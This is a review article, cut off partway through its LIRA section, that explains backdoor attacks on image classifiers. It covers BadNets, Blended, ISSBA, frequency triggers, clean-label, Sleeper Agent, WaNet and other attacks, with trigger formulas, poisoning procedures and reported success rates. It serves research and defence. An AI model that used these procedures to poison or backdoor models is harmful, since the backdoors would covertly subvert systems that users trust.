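# Backdoor attacks and defences in machine learning: methods, ownership marks and experimental toolboxes

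## What a backdoor is and how one gets into a model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On any other input, the model behaves normally. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan". Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. For example, an attacker might make a traffic-sign classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit when it has a yellow sticker on it, but read all other signs correctly.

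A neural network gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's answers match the labels on a collection of example images. Anyone who can alter the examples, the training procedure or the finished weights can therefore add such a rule without writing it into the program's code. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea back to 2013, but the field began to grow quickly in 2017. It now includes a large body of work on detecting and removing backdoors, and some on using them for legitimate purposes, such as proving that somebody has copied a model.

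### Definition and measurement

Take a training set of N examples, each a pair (x, y): an image x and its correct label y. The attacker chooses a target label t, which is the answer that triggered inputs should receive, and a trigger function T, which takes an image and returns it with the trigger added. In the simplest case T overwrites a few pixels in one corner with a white square. The attacker then picks some number P of the examples, replaces each image x with T(x) and, in the usual version, changes its label to t. The share of altered examples is the poisoning rate:

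ρ = P / N

Dirty-label poisoning changes the labels of the poisoned images. Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct, so the attacker has to poison images that already belong to the target class.

The victim trains on the altered set and gets a model f. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, set two conditions for success: triggered inputs must get the attacker's answer, and on clean inputs f must perform about as well as a model trained on the unaltered data. Both conditions carry over to an attacker who never touches the data and edits the weights instead, though the poisoning rate then has no meaning. Two numbers measure them, both on test images that the model did not see in training:

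clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate (ASR) = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

The condition in the second formula matters because it excludes images whose true label is already t. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the ASR over the whole test set, including those images. With ten classes of equal size, a clean model that ignores the trigger would then have an ASR of about 10%.

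Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attacker alters 2,500 images. If the attacker picks them at random, about 250 already belong to the target class and 2,250 come from the other nine. Once the attacker relabels those 2,250, the target class holds about 7,250 images, of which 2,500, or about a third, carry the trigger. A defender who inspects that class therefore faces a much higher concentration of poison than 5%. A clean-label attacker at the same rate would have to alter half of the target class.

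The model learns the trigger because training adjusts its weights to reduce errors on the labels. The altered images show frogs, ships and horses, but they all have the same label. The little square is the only feature they share, so responding to it is an easy way to predict that label.

Far fewer images can be enough. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) run experiments in *BackdoorBench*, a software library for comparing attacks and defences, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, which is 50 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. *Poison in the Well* (2025) describes attacks at rates below 0.05%, or fewer than 25 images.

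### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reported the founding experiment. Training a large network was expensive, so a user might send its architecture and training data to a cloud service and get the weights back. The user didn't fully trust the service and would accept the model only if it reached a required accuracy on images the user had kept aside. The experiment tested whether a malicious trainer could pass that check and still deliver a model with a backdoor.

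The user has fixed the architecture, so the attacker can't use the easy method of adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the main one. Instead, the attacker must find weights that make a single network both perform its normal task and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found such weights by poisoning the training set.

They began with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a small network that read 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. They added triggered copies of randomly chosen digits to the training data with false labels, and with the single-pixel trigger they tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. In every case the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the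 network failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. A harder variant, in which the trigger makes the network read each digit as the next one up, worked on more than 99% of triggered images. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of the network without a backdoor, so the user's accuracy check would not have caught this attack or the earlier ones.

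The attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training data, a large share by later standards. Some runs converged only after changes to the training settings, which a malicious trainer can make but someone who only supplies data can't.

In a more realistic experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a detector to find traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They used a US dataset of 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified stop signs with these triggers as speed limits 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the time, respectively. Their average accuracy on images without triggers was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The bomb backdoor was easier to notice than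 its average suggests, because accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a user who checked each class separately might have seen this. In another version, the trigger caused the network to assign signs to a random wrong class. Its accuracy on triggered images was 1.3%, against 82.0% for the network without a backdoor when tested with the same stickers.

They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A test on one sign shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it does.

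The last experiment tested what happens when somebody reuses the poisoned model for another task. In transfer learning, a user downloads a trained network, keeps the early layers, which pick out general visual features, and retrains only the final ones on new data. Gu and colleagues did this with the US network and clean images of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. On clean signs, the resulting model was at least as accurate as its counterpart without the backdoor (74.9% against 72.7%). When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%. The trigger also lowered the accuracy of the network without the backdoor, from 72.7% to 70.2%, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11 points of the 13-point drop.

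The paper's abstract gives a larger drop, 25%, which appears to come from a strengthened version of the attack. The researchers had found groups of neurons in the US network that fired only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by a factor k before passing the model on. With k = 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network's figure, and clean accuracy fell to 68.3%. With k = 100, the two accuracies were 30.8% and 59.4%, and a user who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would probably have rejected the model.

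After the retraining, the trigger still made the Swedish network unreliable, but it did not steer the network to an answer the attacker had chosen.

A backdoored model could reach users through a public repository. At the time, the most popular source of pre-trained networks was the Caffe Model Zoo, a public list of 39 models. Gu and colleagues found that 22 entries had no checksum, a short code that lets users verify that a file is the one its publisher released. One model's checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch.

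### Adversarial examples, plain poisoning and spurious correlations

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, usually computed for that input alone, that makes a model trained without tampering give the wrong output. The attacker doesn't need access to training but does need access to the finished model, often for many queries, to work out the change. A backdoor attacker prepares the attack before the model is in use. After that, they can add a trigger of their own choosing to an input without computing anything.

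Universal adversarial patches, single patterns that fool a model with no backdoor on many different images, closely resemble backdoors. Gao and colleagues liken them to a "ghost" backdoor, but note that the model determines what the patch looks like and that the patch usually succeeds less often than a planted trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) adds that anyone can in principle find and exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas only someone with a secret key can use the backdoors it constructs.

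Data poisoning is a wider category than backdoors, and much of it involves no trigger. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates availability attacks, which make a system useless, from integrity attacks, which make it give answers that suit the attacker. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe a simple availability attack in which someone sends a spam filter plenty of spam full of words from legitimate mail. The filter then starts to block legitimate mail, which its owner will soon notice. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) distinguishes poisoning that gets one chosen image misclassified from a backdoor, which works on any image that carries the trigger patch. To use a backdoor, the attacker must therefore be able to alter the input as well. According to NIST,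 backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

Spurious correlations, the shortcuts that models learn from data that nobody has tampered with, are much harder to tell apart from backdoors. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that adding a tennis ball to a photograph pushes a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, toward the answer "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers did the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10. They then made a backdoor that looks like one of these shortcuts. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, so each altered picture was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat. After training, a hat on some other object skewed the model's predictions toward "cat".

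They conclude from this that a trigger can't be told apart from an ordinary feature without assuming something about what natural data or attacks look like. The hat example is hard to argue with, and if they are right, every defence depends on such an assumption and fails when it is false.

Some evidence suggests that the overlap is common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most types of planted backdoor, including a working patch trigger in a network that nobody had tampered with. A detector that flagged such a model would have found a real weakness, but it would be wrong to conclude that someone had planted it. More recently, *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) has used the word "backdoor" for an attack that changes no data or weights and uses no trigger, which falls outside the definition above.

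### Who can plant one

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey, describe three kinds of outsider on whom a user may depend.

A data supplier, who may be a stranger to the developer, can alter only the training set. Goldblum and colleagues note that developers gather training data from anonymous sources on the web, so an attacker can put bad images online and wait for a web scraper to collect them. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes the current form of this threat. The attacker can change the dataset at will but doesn't know the architecture or the training objective. The defender controls the training but has no other data and doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

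The attacker in BadNets is a training service that receives clean data and can modify it freely. It can also change the training procedure, but not the architecture, because the user would notice.

A publisher of ready-trained models controls everything up to delivery. In the scenario of *DeBackdoor* (2025), the developer receives a program to run and a few clean samples to check it with, and can do little more than feed it inputs and observe the outputs. An attacker who publishes the model can do more than one who only supplies data, and the defender can do less. A publisher can therefore also use a data supplier's attacks, and a defence that works on a publisher's model also works for someone who trained their own.

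Gao and colleagues add some less obvious routes, including the code libraries used for training, devices that train a model jointly, and tampering with a computer's memory while the model runs.

*BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), another software library, divides attacks into three classes. In a poison-only attack, the attacker changes training data but does not control the training process. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker runs or alters that process and can, for example, adjust the trigger and the weights together. In a model-modifying attack, the attacker changes a network directly, by inserting a malicious component or flipping critical bits of its stored weights. BadNets counts as poison-only because it requires only altered data, even though the original experimenters did the training themselves. Other papers classify attacks differently. *Undetectable Backdoors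 in Model Parameters* (2026), for example, groups everything beyond data poisoning under "supply-chain attacks".

### The usual datasets and networks

A handful of image collections recur throughout this literature.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Test images | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 28 × 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32 |
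| CIFAR-100 | everyday objects and animals | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | varies, often resized to 32 × 32 |
| Tiny ImageNet | reduced version of ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 64 × 64 |
| ImageNet | photographs of many kinds | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | usually 224 × 224 |

Published dataset figures vary a little. The survey by Li and colleagues lists 34,799 training images for GTSRB, probably because some copies set aside 4,410 for validation. Wu and colleagues list CIFAR-100 images as 64 × 64 pixels.

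The networks are either convolutional networks or vision transformers (ViTs). Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, so that early layers respond to edges and areas of colour and later ones to whole shapes. VGG is a plain stack of such layers. ResNet adds connections that skip over layers, which makes deep stacks easier to train, and its 18-layer version is the usual choice in backdoor research. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and computes how much information each patch should take from every other patch.

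The baseline for a backdoored model's clean accuracy is the accuracy of a model trained without an attack, and it varies widely by task. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an 18-layer ResNet trained this way reached 93.65% on CIFAR-10, 98.11% on GTSRB, 70.97% on CIFAR-100 and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet. A vision transformer did better on all four, with 76.98% on Tiny ImageNet, and a 19-layer VGG network did worse, with 44.94%.

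## Attacks that only poison the training data

An attacker who can only supply training data mainly chooses what the trigger looks like and whether to change the labels. BadNets used a visible patch and false labels, so anyone who looked through the data could notice that a stop sign with a sticker on it was labelled "speed limit". Most later attacks make the trigger harder to see, keep the labels correct, or both.

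### How researchers classify triggers

Wu and colleagues sort the 20 attacks in BackdoorBench by properties of their triggers. A person can see a visible trigger, such as the BadNets square, but not an invisible one, such as faint noise. A local trigger covers a small area, while a global one, such as faint stripes, changes the whole image. A sample-agnostic trigger is the same on every image, and a sample-specific one differs from image to image. An additive trigger lays a pattern over the existing pixel values. WaNet, which bends the picture very slightly, is non-additive because it moves the existing content.

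The survey by Li and colleagues also separates digital triggers from physical ones. An attacker adds a digital trigger by editing the image file, and a physical trigger by putting a real object in front of the camera, like the Post-it on the stop sign. The survey cites experiments in which digital attacks failed in the physical world because a change of viewpoint or distance altered the trigger's position and appearance. It also covers semantic triggers, which are ordinary features of a scene. An attacker who gives every green car in the training set a false label can later use any green car as the trigger, without editing any images.

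Abbasi and colleagues group triggers into broader types: patches, blended or frequency patterns, semantic features, and transformations such as warping. They accept that one attack may fit several types.

### Blended: a faint picture over the whole image

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the attack that the toolboxes call Blended. It mixes a pattern k, an image of the same size as the input, into the input x:

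T(x) = α · k + (1 − α) · x

The blend ratio α sets how strongly the pattern k shows. At α = 0.02, no pixel changes by more than about 5 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacker mixes the pattern into some photographs, gives them all the target label and adds them to the training set. The attacker can use a small α for these photographs, to hide the pattern from people who inspect the training data, and a larger α at test time, to make the backdoor more likely to respond.

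Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition network, using a dataset of about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. One pattern was a picture of Hello Kitty. With 115 poisoned images at α = 0.02, the ASR was 37% when they tested at α = 0.1 and 83% at α = 0.2. With 577 poisoned images, the two rates rose to 93% and almost 100%. A pattern of random noise was harder to see at the same α, but the attack needed a higher α to succeed. With 115 poisoned images at α = 0.2, the ASR reached 97% only when the test images used α = 0.5. Accuracy on clean faces stayed above 97% in all these runs, close to the 97.83% of a network without a backdoor.

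The 115 poisoned images are only about 0.02% of the collection, but they are all labelled as the same person. The average person has about 470 frames, so the poisoned images would make up roughly a fifth of a typical target's images.

It is hard to spread a faint pattern over a whole scene in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also tried glasses as a trigger. They blended a picture of the glasses into the training faces at α = 0.2 and used it at full strength in testing. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave an ASR above 90%. With large black-framed glasses, the same number gave 7.25%, probably because thin frames cover less of the face.

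They then photographed five friends in real glasses, each from five angles, and found that the training data had to include some real photographs as well as edited ones. For two of the friends, 20 real and 20 edited images were enough for the sunglasses to activate the backdoor in every photograph. For the other three, the ASR stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. Different glasses never activated the backdoor.

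### ISSBA: a different trigger for every image

A defender may be able to work out the pattern that images poisoned with Blended share by comparing them. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack with no shared pattern, named ISSBA in BackdoorBox and SSBA in BackdoorBench. It uses techniques from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside pictures.

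The attacker first trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target label, and produces a nearly identical image with the string hidden in it. The decoder recovers the string from that image. Training penalises visible changes and decoding errors. The attacker then runs the encoder on some training images, always with the same string, and changes their labels to the target. The victim trains a network on the resulting data as usual, and the network learns to associate traces of the string with the target label. To activate the backdoor, the attacker runs the encoder on a new image, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

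The experiments used 200 classes of ImageNet and photographs of 100 celebrities. At a 10% poisoning rate, the ASR was 99.5% on ImageNet and 100% on the faces, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both. A 2% rate still gave an ASR above 95%. An encoder trained on one dataset also worked on the other, so an attacker could reuse it. The victim's network assigned the target label even to almost all images of random noise that the encoder had processed, so it had evidently learned to recognise marks that the encoder leaves on any picture.

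The false labels are easy to detect, even though the pixel changes are hard to see. Each of the 200 ImageNet classes had 500 training images, so a 10% rate means 10,000 poisoned images. After relabelling, the target class would hold about 10,450 images and every other class about 450. A defender could notice this just by counting the images in each class. At a 2% rate, the target class would still be about five times as large as the others. Counting helps less when the classes are already uneven, as Chen and colleagues found in their face data.

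### Frequency triggers

An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns instead of a grid of pixels. Low frequencies represent broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies represent edges and fine texture. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, converts an image from pixels to wave patterns.

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) applied the DCT to images with older triggers, including the BadNets square and Blended. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, but all the triggered images had an unusual amount in the high ones. The sharp edges of a patch add high frequencies, and blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more than they normally would. A detector based on this excess caught 98.5% of triggered images on average.

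They then built a smooth trigger without the excess high frequencies. They started with a blank pattern and a classifier trained on clean data. For each image that did not yet receive the target label, they computed the pixel changes that would push it toward that label, removed the high frequencies and added the rest to the pattern. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the trigger had an ASR of 97.25%, and clean accuracy was 84.54%, against 85.50% without an attack. Blurred versions of ordinary patches and pictures did worse, with an average ASR of 75.54% and a clean accuracy of 76.29%.

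The search for a trigger stops only when the pattern fools the clean classifier often enough, so the trigger is partly a universal adversarial pattern. Some of its 97.25% success rate may therefore not depend on the poisoning.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, inserted a trigger, called FTrojan, directly into the frequencies. The procedure has five steps:

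1. Convert the image from red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour.
2. Divide the colour channels into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and apply the DCT to each.
3. Add a fixed amount to one middle and one high frequency.
4. Reverse the DCT.
5. Convert the image back to red, green and blue.

For CIFAR-10 the fixed amount was 30. With the usual scaling of the DCT, changing one frequency by this amount shifts each value in a colour channel by at most about 2 steps out of 255. The change is tiny, but it is the same in every poisoned image, and convolutional networks can learn it.

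At a 5% poisoning rate, the ASR ranged from 99.25% to 99.97% on five datasets. (Wang and colleagues report an average of 98.78%, but the five figures they list average 99.67%.) On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.1% was enough for a high ASR. Moving the trigger to a lower frequency, where natural images have more energy, reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 13.72%.

*FIBA*, another frequency attack, mixes the low frequencies of two images. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) points out that the triggers of both FIBA and FTrojan, though invisible in the image, are visible in its frequencies.

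### Why correct labels make the attack harder

In their standard form, all of these attacks change labels, so a person checking the training data could notice a picture of a frog labelled "ship" even without spotting the trigger. A clean-label attack avoids this mismatch.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) explains that poisoning is difficult when the images keep their correct labels, because the network can classify them without using the trigger. If a picture of a frog is labelled "ship", only the trigger predicts that label. In a picture of a ship, the hull and the water around it already predict the label well, so the training error soon becomes small. Small errors cause only small changes to the weights, so training does little to connect the trigger with the class.

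Guo and colleagues describe an early attempt that changed a single pixel in every training image of the target class. The network learned to rely on the pixel but stopped recognising ordinary images of that class, which anyone testing the model would have noticed. A useful clean-label attack has to leave some images of the target class unaltered and still get the network to learn the trigger.

### Making the original content harder to learn

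In the label-consistent attack, the attacker slightly changes some images of the target class so that they are hard for a network to classify but still show the same object to a person. The attacker can either turn them into adversarial examples against their own model or alter them with a generative model. The attacker then adds the trigger and leaves the labels unchanged. Because the usual features of the class no longer predict the label reliably in these images, training pushes the network to rely on the trigger.

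Wang and colleagues tested this method with FTrojan on CIFAR-10. They perturbed the images first and raised the trigger strength from 30 to 50. The ASR was 97.69%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.12% to 84.90%. With only the middle frequency as a trigger, the ASR was 53.33%, much lower than the 99.90% that the dirty-label version had reached with a weaker trigger. The poisoning rate was 5%, as in their other experiments. If that is a share of the whole training set, they altered half of the target class.

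### Strong patterns: SIG and Refool

SIG leaves the original content alone and uses a pattern that a network can learn easily. In its best-known form, the attacker adds a wave to each image, which appears as faint vertical stripes:

v(i, j) = Δ · sin(2π · j · f / w)

Here i and j are the row and column of a pixel, w is the width of the image, f is the number of waves across it and Δ is their strength. Guo and colleagues give an example with f = 6 and Δ = 20/256, which changes a pixel by up to 20 of its 256 levels. The attacker can use a weak wave in training and a stronger one at test time, as with Blended. The original experiments used MNIST and GTSRB and poisoned 20% or 30% of the target class.

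Refool uses reflections as triggers, like those in a photograph taken through a window. The attacker blurs a second picture as a camera would and adds it to the first, so a person may mistake the reflection for an ordinary flaw in the photograph. According to Guo and colleagues, Refool reached an ASR of 91% when the attacker poisoned 20% of the target class, compared with 73% for SIG on the same task.

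Wang and colleagues found the opposite order. SIG had an ASR of 92.56% on GTSRB and 95.76% on CIFAR-10, while Refool had 56.52% and 73.20%. They used a poisoning rate of 5%, which on GTSRB is about 1,960 images, more than twice the size of an average class. They therefore probably either changed labels or calculated the rate in some other way. The two comparisons may not have tested the same attacks, so neither is a good basis for ranking SIG and Refool.

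Guo and colleagues also describe a 2021 attack that needs far fewer poisoned images. It converts a trigger picture into faint noise that produces similar responses in a network's early layers, and mixes this noise into images of the target class. Poisoning 0.5% of the class gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 (25 images).

### Gradient matching: Sleeper Agent

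In a hidden-trigger attack, unlike the attacks described so far, the training images do not contain the trigger. The idea developed from feature collision, in which the attacker changes an image of the target class until it is close to a different image in feature space, while keeping its appearance nearly the same. Feature collision makes the network misclassify one chosen image, and a single poisoned image can be enough if the victim takes a ready-made network and retrains only its last layer. If the victim retrains every layer, the images move in feature space and are no longer close. Guo and colleagues report an average success rate of about 60% in that case with 50 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. A later version made the network respond to a patch on any image, but the victim again retrained only the last layer.

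Sleeper Agent, published in 2022, works on networks that the victim trains from scratch. It matches gradients instead of features. A gradient is the list of directions in which training would move each weight to reduce an error. The attacker wants the victim's weights to move in the direction that reduces the error

L( f(T(x)), t )

for triggered images x from other classes. The attacker can't add those images with the label t, because the label would be false. Instead, they make small changes δ to correctly labelled images z of the target class, and choose the changes so that the gradient of

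L( f(z + δ), t )

points in nearly the same direction. Each time the victim takes a training step on the altered images, the step also brings triggered images closer to the target label. The trigger itself, a visible patch, first appears when the attacker uses the backdoor.

The attacker needs their own network, similar to the victim's, to compute gradients. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that optimised attacks often fit one architecture too closely and work less well on others.

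### A trigger optimised on the target class: Narcissus

Narcissus changes the trigger instead of the images' original content. The attacker trains a model and searches for one faint pattern that, when added to images of the target class, makes the model even more confident in the target label. This pattern concentrates the features that distinguish the class, so the victim's network tends to use it even on images that were already easy to classify. The search requires examples of the target class but not the rest of the victim's training set.

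Guo and colleagues describe an earlier dirty-label attack that also began with a pattern to which networks already respond, in this case a universal adversarial perturbation. It reached an ASR of about 90% on GTSRB at poisoning rates between 1.7% and 4.7%. Experimenters should also test any trigger of this type on a model trained without poison. If the pattern often works there too, the ASR overstates the effect of the poisoning.

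### The ceiling on clean-label poisoning

A clean-label attacker can't alter more images than the target class contains. Guo and colleagues measure poisoning within a class by its own ratio, β, the share of that class that carries poison. If the target class has n of the N training images, the overall poisoning rate is

ρ = β · n / N

Since β can't exceed 1, ρ can't exceed n / N. With K classes of equal size, the limit is 1 / K.

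| Dataset | Average images per class | Highest possible clean-label rate | Images altered when β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| GTSRB | 912 | 2.3% (varies by class) | 182 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1% | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 0.5% | 100 |
| ImageNet | 1,281 | 0.1% | 256 |

A whole class is 1% of the training data in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and about 0.1% in ImageNet, which has 1,000. An attacker who adds new images instead of altering existing ones could exceed these limits, but this would make the class larger.

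The ceiling on clean-label poisoning rates complicates comparisons at a fixed rate. A clean-label attack can't reach some of the rates that Wu and colleagues use, such as 5% and 10% on CIFAR-100 or even 1% on Tiny ImageNet. Even at a rate both kinds of attack can reach, the poisoned images can be distributed very differently. At 1% on CIFAR-100, a dirty-label attacker takes 500 images from anywhere in the dataset, while a clean-label attacker has to poison all 500 images in the target class.

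In Wu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a model with the label-consistent backdoor correctly classified 99% of a clean sample of training images at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 92% at 10%. They conclude that the model fits clean images less well when there is more poison. However, 10% is the limit for this attack, at which every training image of the target class carries the trigger, as in the single-pixel attack. If the model no longer recognised clean images of that class, this alone could lower its accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

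### Which examples to poison

Most experiments choose the images to poison at random, and Wu and colleagues note that the ASR often varies considerably between runs of the same attack. To test whether a deliberate choice works better, they trained a clean model and recorded its confidence in each class for every training image. They then compared random choice with three other methods, using four attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. These methods poison the images with the lowest confidence in the correct label, the most even spread of confidence over all the classes, or the smallest gap in confidence between the two most likely classes.

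At a 10% poisoning rate, the selection method made little difference. At 1%, random selection and the smallest gap generally did better than the other two methods. No method was reliably better than random selection, and Wu and colleagues call finding one an open problem.

All four attacks (BadNets, Blended, the smooth frequency trigger and ISSBA) were dirty-label, so the results may not carry over to clean-label attacks. Clean-label attackers have more reason to choose difficult images, because the label-consistent attack works by making images difficult. According to Guo and colleagues, the hidden-trigger attack that came before Sleeper Agent chose images that were already close to triggered images in feature space, so the pixel changes had less distance to cover.

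### Attacks that fit two categories

The two toolboxes classify several attacks differently. BackdoorBench lists the label-consistent attack as visible, while BackdoorBox, by Li and colleagues, lists it as invisible. Both can be right, because the attacker can set the strength of the patch. BackdoorBench treats Refool's trigger as the same for every image, while BackdoorBox treats it as sample-specific. Refool adds reflections by a fixed rule, but the reflected scene can vary. BackdoorBox lists WaNet as poison-only, while BackdoorBench lists it as an attack in which the attacker controls training.

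FTrojan is more strictly additive than Blended, apart from rounding and the limits of the pixel scale, although BackdoorBench classifies Blended as additive and FTrojan as non-additive. BackdoorBench also classifies Blended as sample-agnostic, but Blended changes each image x by α · (k − x), which depends on x even though the pattern k is constant. FTrojan's label reflects that the attacker works with frequencies, but the DCT is linear, so adding a fixed amount to a frequency is the same as adding a fixed pattern to the pixels. Wang and colleagues note that once they have the pattern, they can add it directly and skip the transforms, or even print it on a nearly transparent film.

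Some attacks change category between training and testing. BackdoorBox describes Sleeper Agent by its changes to the training images, which are invisible and differ from image to image, but at test time the trigger is a visible patch that works on any image. The blended glasses are faint and digital in the edited training images, but visible and physical when somebody wears them.

ISSBA is a more serious case because researchers use it to test whether a defence can handle sample-specific triggers. Its designers, Li and colleagues, call a trigger sample-specific if no two images carry the same one. Such a trigger may still work on other images. When Li and colleagues added the noise computed for one image to another, the ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet but only from 100% to 98.1% on the celebrity faces, possibly because faces resemble one another. A defence that looks for one pattern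 that works on every image could therefore succeed against ISSBA on faces but fail on ImageNet.

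## Attacks by whoever trains or edits the model

An attacker who runs the training can adjust the trigger and the weights together, whereas someone who only supplies data has to choose a trigger before the victim starts training. The attacker can also add examples that teach the network when not to respond, and test the model before handing it over. The victim usually receives only the finished model and so can't inspect the training data.

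### Input-Aware: a trigger that fits one image

On faces, ISSBA's triggers usually worked on other images too. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, used control of training to prevent most of this reuse. They trained the classifier f together with a second network, a generator g, which takes an image and produces a trigger for it. The trigger consists of a mask m, which sets how strongly each pixel changes, and a pattern p, which supplies the new colours:

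T(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · p

For each training image x, the procedure picks one of these options at random:

- With a probability of 10%, it adds the image's own trigger and changes the label to the target.
- With a probability of 10%, it adds a trigger that the generator made for a different image x′, and keeps the correct label.
- Otherwise it leaves the image and the label alone.

The borrowed triggers teach the classifier to respond only when trigger and image match. The generator could still defeat the purpose by producing the same pattern every time, so training also penalises it for a lack of variety:

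L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

This term becomes very large when two different images get nearly identical triggers.

On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.32% and clean accuracy was 94.65%. When an image carried a borrowed trigger, the classifier gave the correct label 88.16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.80% on GTSRB. Both additions were necessary. Without borrowed triggers in training, CIFAR-10 accuracy on such images fell from 88% to about 10%, so a trigger made for one image worked on practically any other. Without the variety term, the generator produced a single pattern. The classifier was then trained to give both the target label and the correct label for the same input, and it learned nothing. With neither addition, the result was an ordinary backdoor like BadNets.

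The triggers are visible, and Nguyen and Tran concede that they look unnatural. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) trained a generator and a classifier together before Nguyen and Tran did, but its generator starts from random noise instead of the image.

### WaNet: a slight warp

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) replaces the added pattern with a slight distortion of the whole image. The attacker lays a 4 × 4 grid of control points over the image and gives each point a small random shift. Smooth interpolation between the points gives a shift for every pixel, and the attacker trims any shift that would reach beyond the edge. The attacker generates this warping field, M, once and uses it on every image. Each pixel of the warped image takes its colour from a slightly displaced point in the original.

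Ordinary poisoning with these images gave a high ASR, but the network learned to respond to tiny pixel-level traces of the warping process instead of the warp itself. A defence that searches for small trigger patterns exposed the model by finding a few scattered dots that activated the backdoor.

Nguyen and Tran fixed this with "noise mode". They warp 10% of the training images with M and give them the target label, then warp another 20% with M plus random noise and keep their correct labels. Since both groups contain similar pixel-level traces, only the exact warp predicts the target label. They describe the noise as Gaussian, but their formula draws values between −1 and 1. On CIFAR-10 the ASR was 99.55%, and accuracy was 94.15% on clean images and 93.55% on images with a noisy warp.

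WaNet assumes that the attacker fully controls training. A data supplier could submit the noisy images too, because their labels are correct. This may be why BackdoorBox lists the attack as poison-only. But the supplier would have to alter 30% of the dataset.

To test how visible the alterations were, Nguyen and Tran explained each attack to 40 people and asked them to sort 50 traffic-sign images, half of them altered, into genuine and fake. For WaNet, 28% of the answers were wrong, compared with at most 7.7% for a patch, Blended, SIG and Refool. People sometimes spotted WaNet's changes because a round sign was not quite round.

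### LIRA: trigger and classifier as one optimisation problem

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, wrote the joint search for a trigger and a classifier as a two-level problem. Let θ be the classifier's weights and ξ the weights of a generator that adds faint noise to an image. The upper level chooses the classifier:

minimise over θ: Σ [ α · L(f_θ(x), y) + β · L(f_θ(T_ξ\*(x)), t) ]

The lower level chooses the best generator for that classifier:

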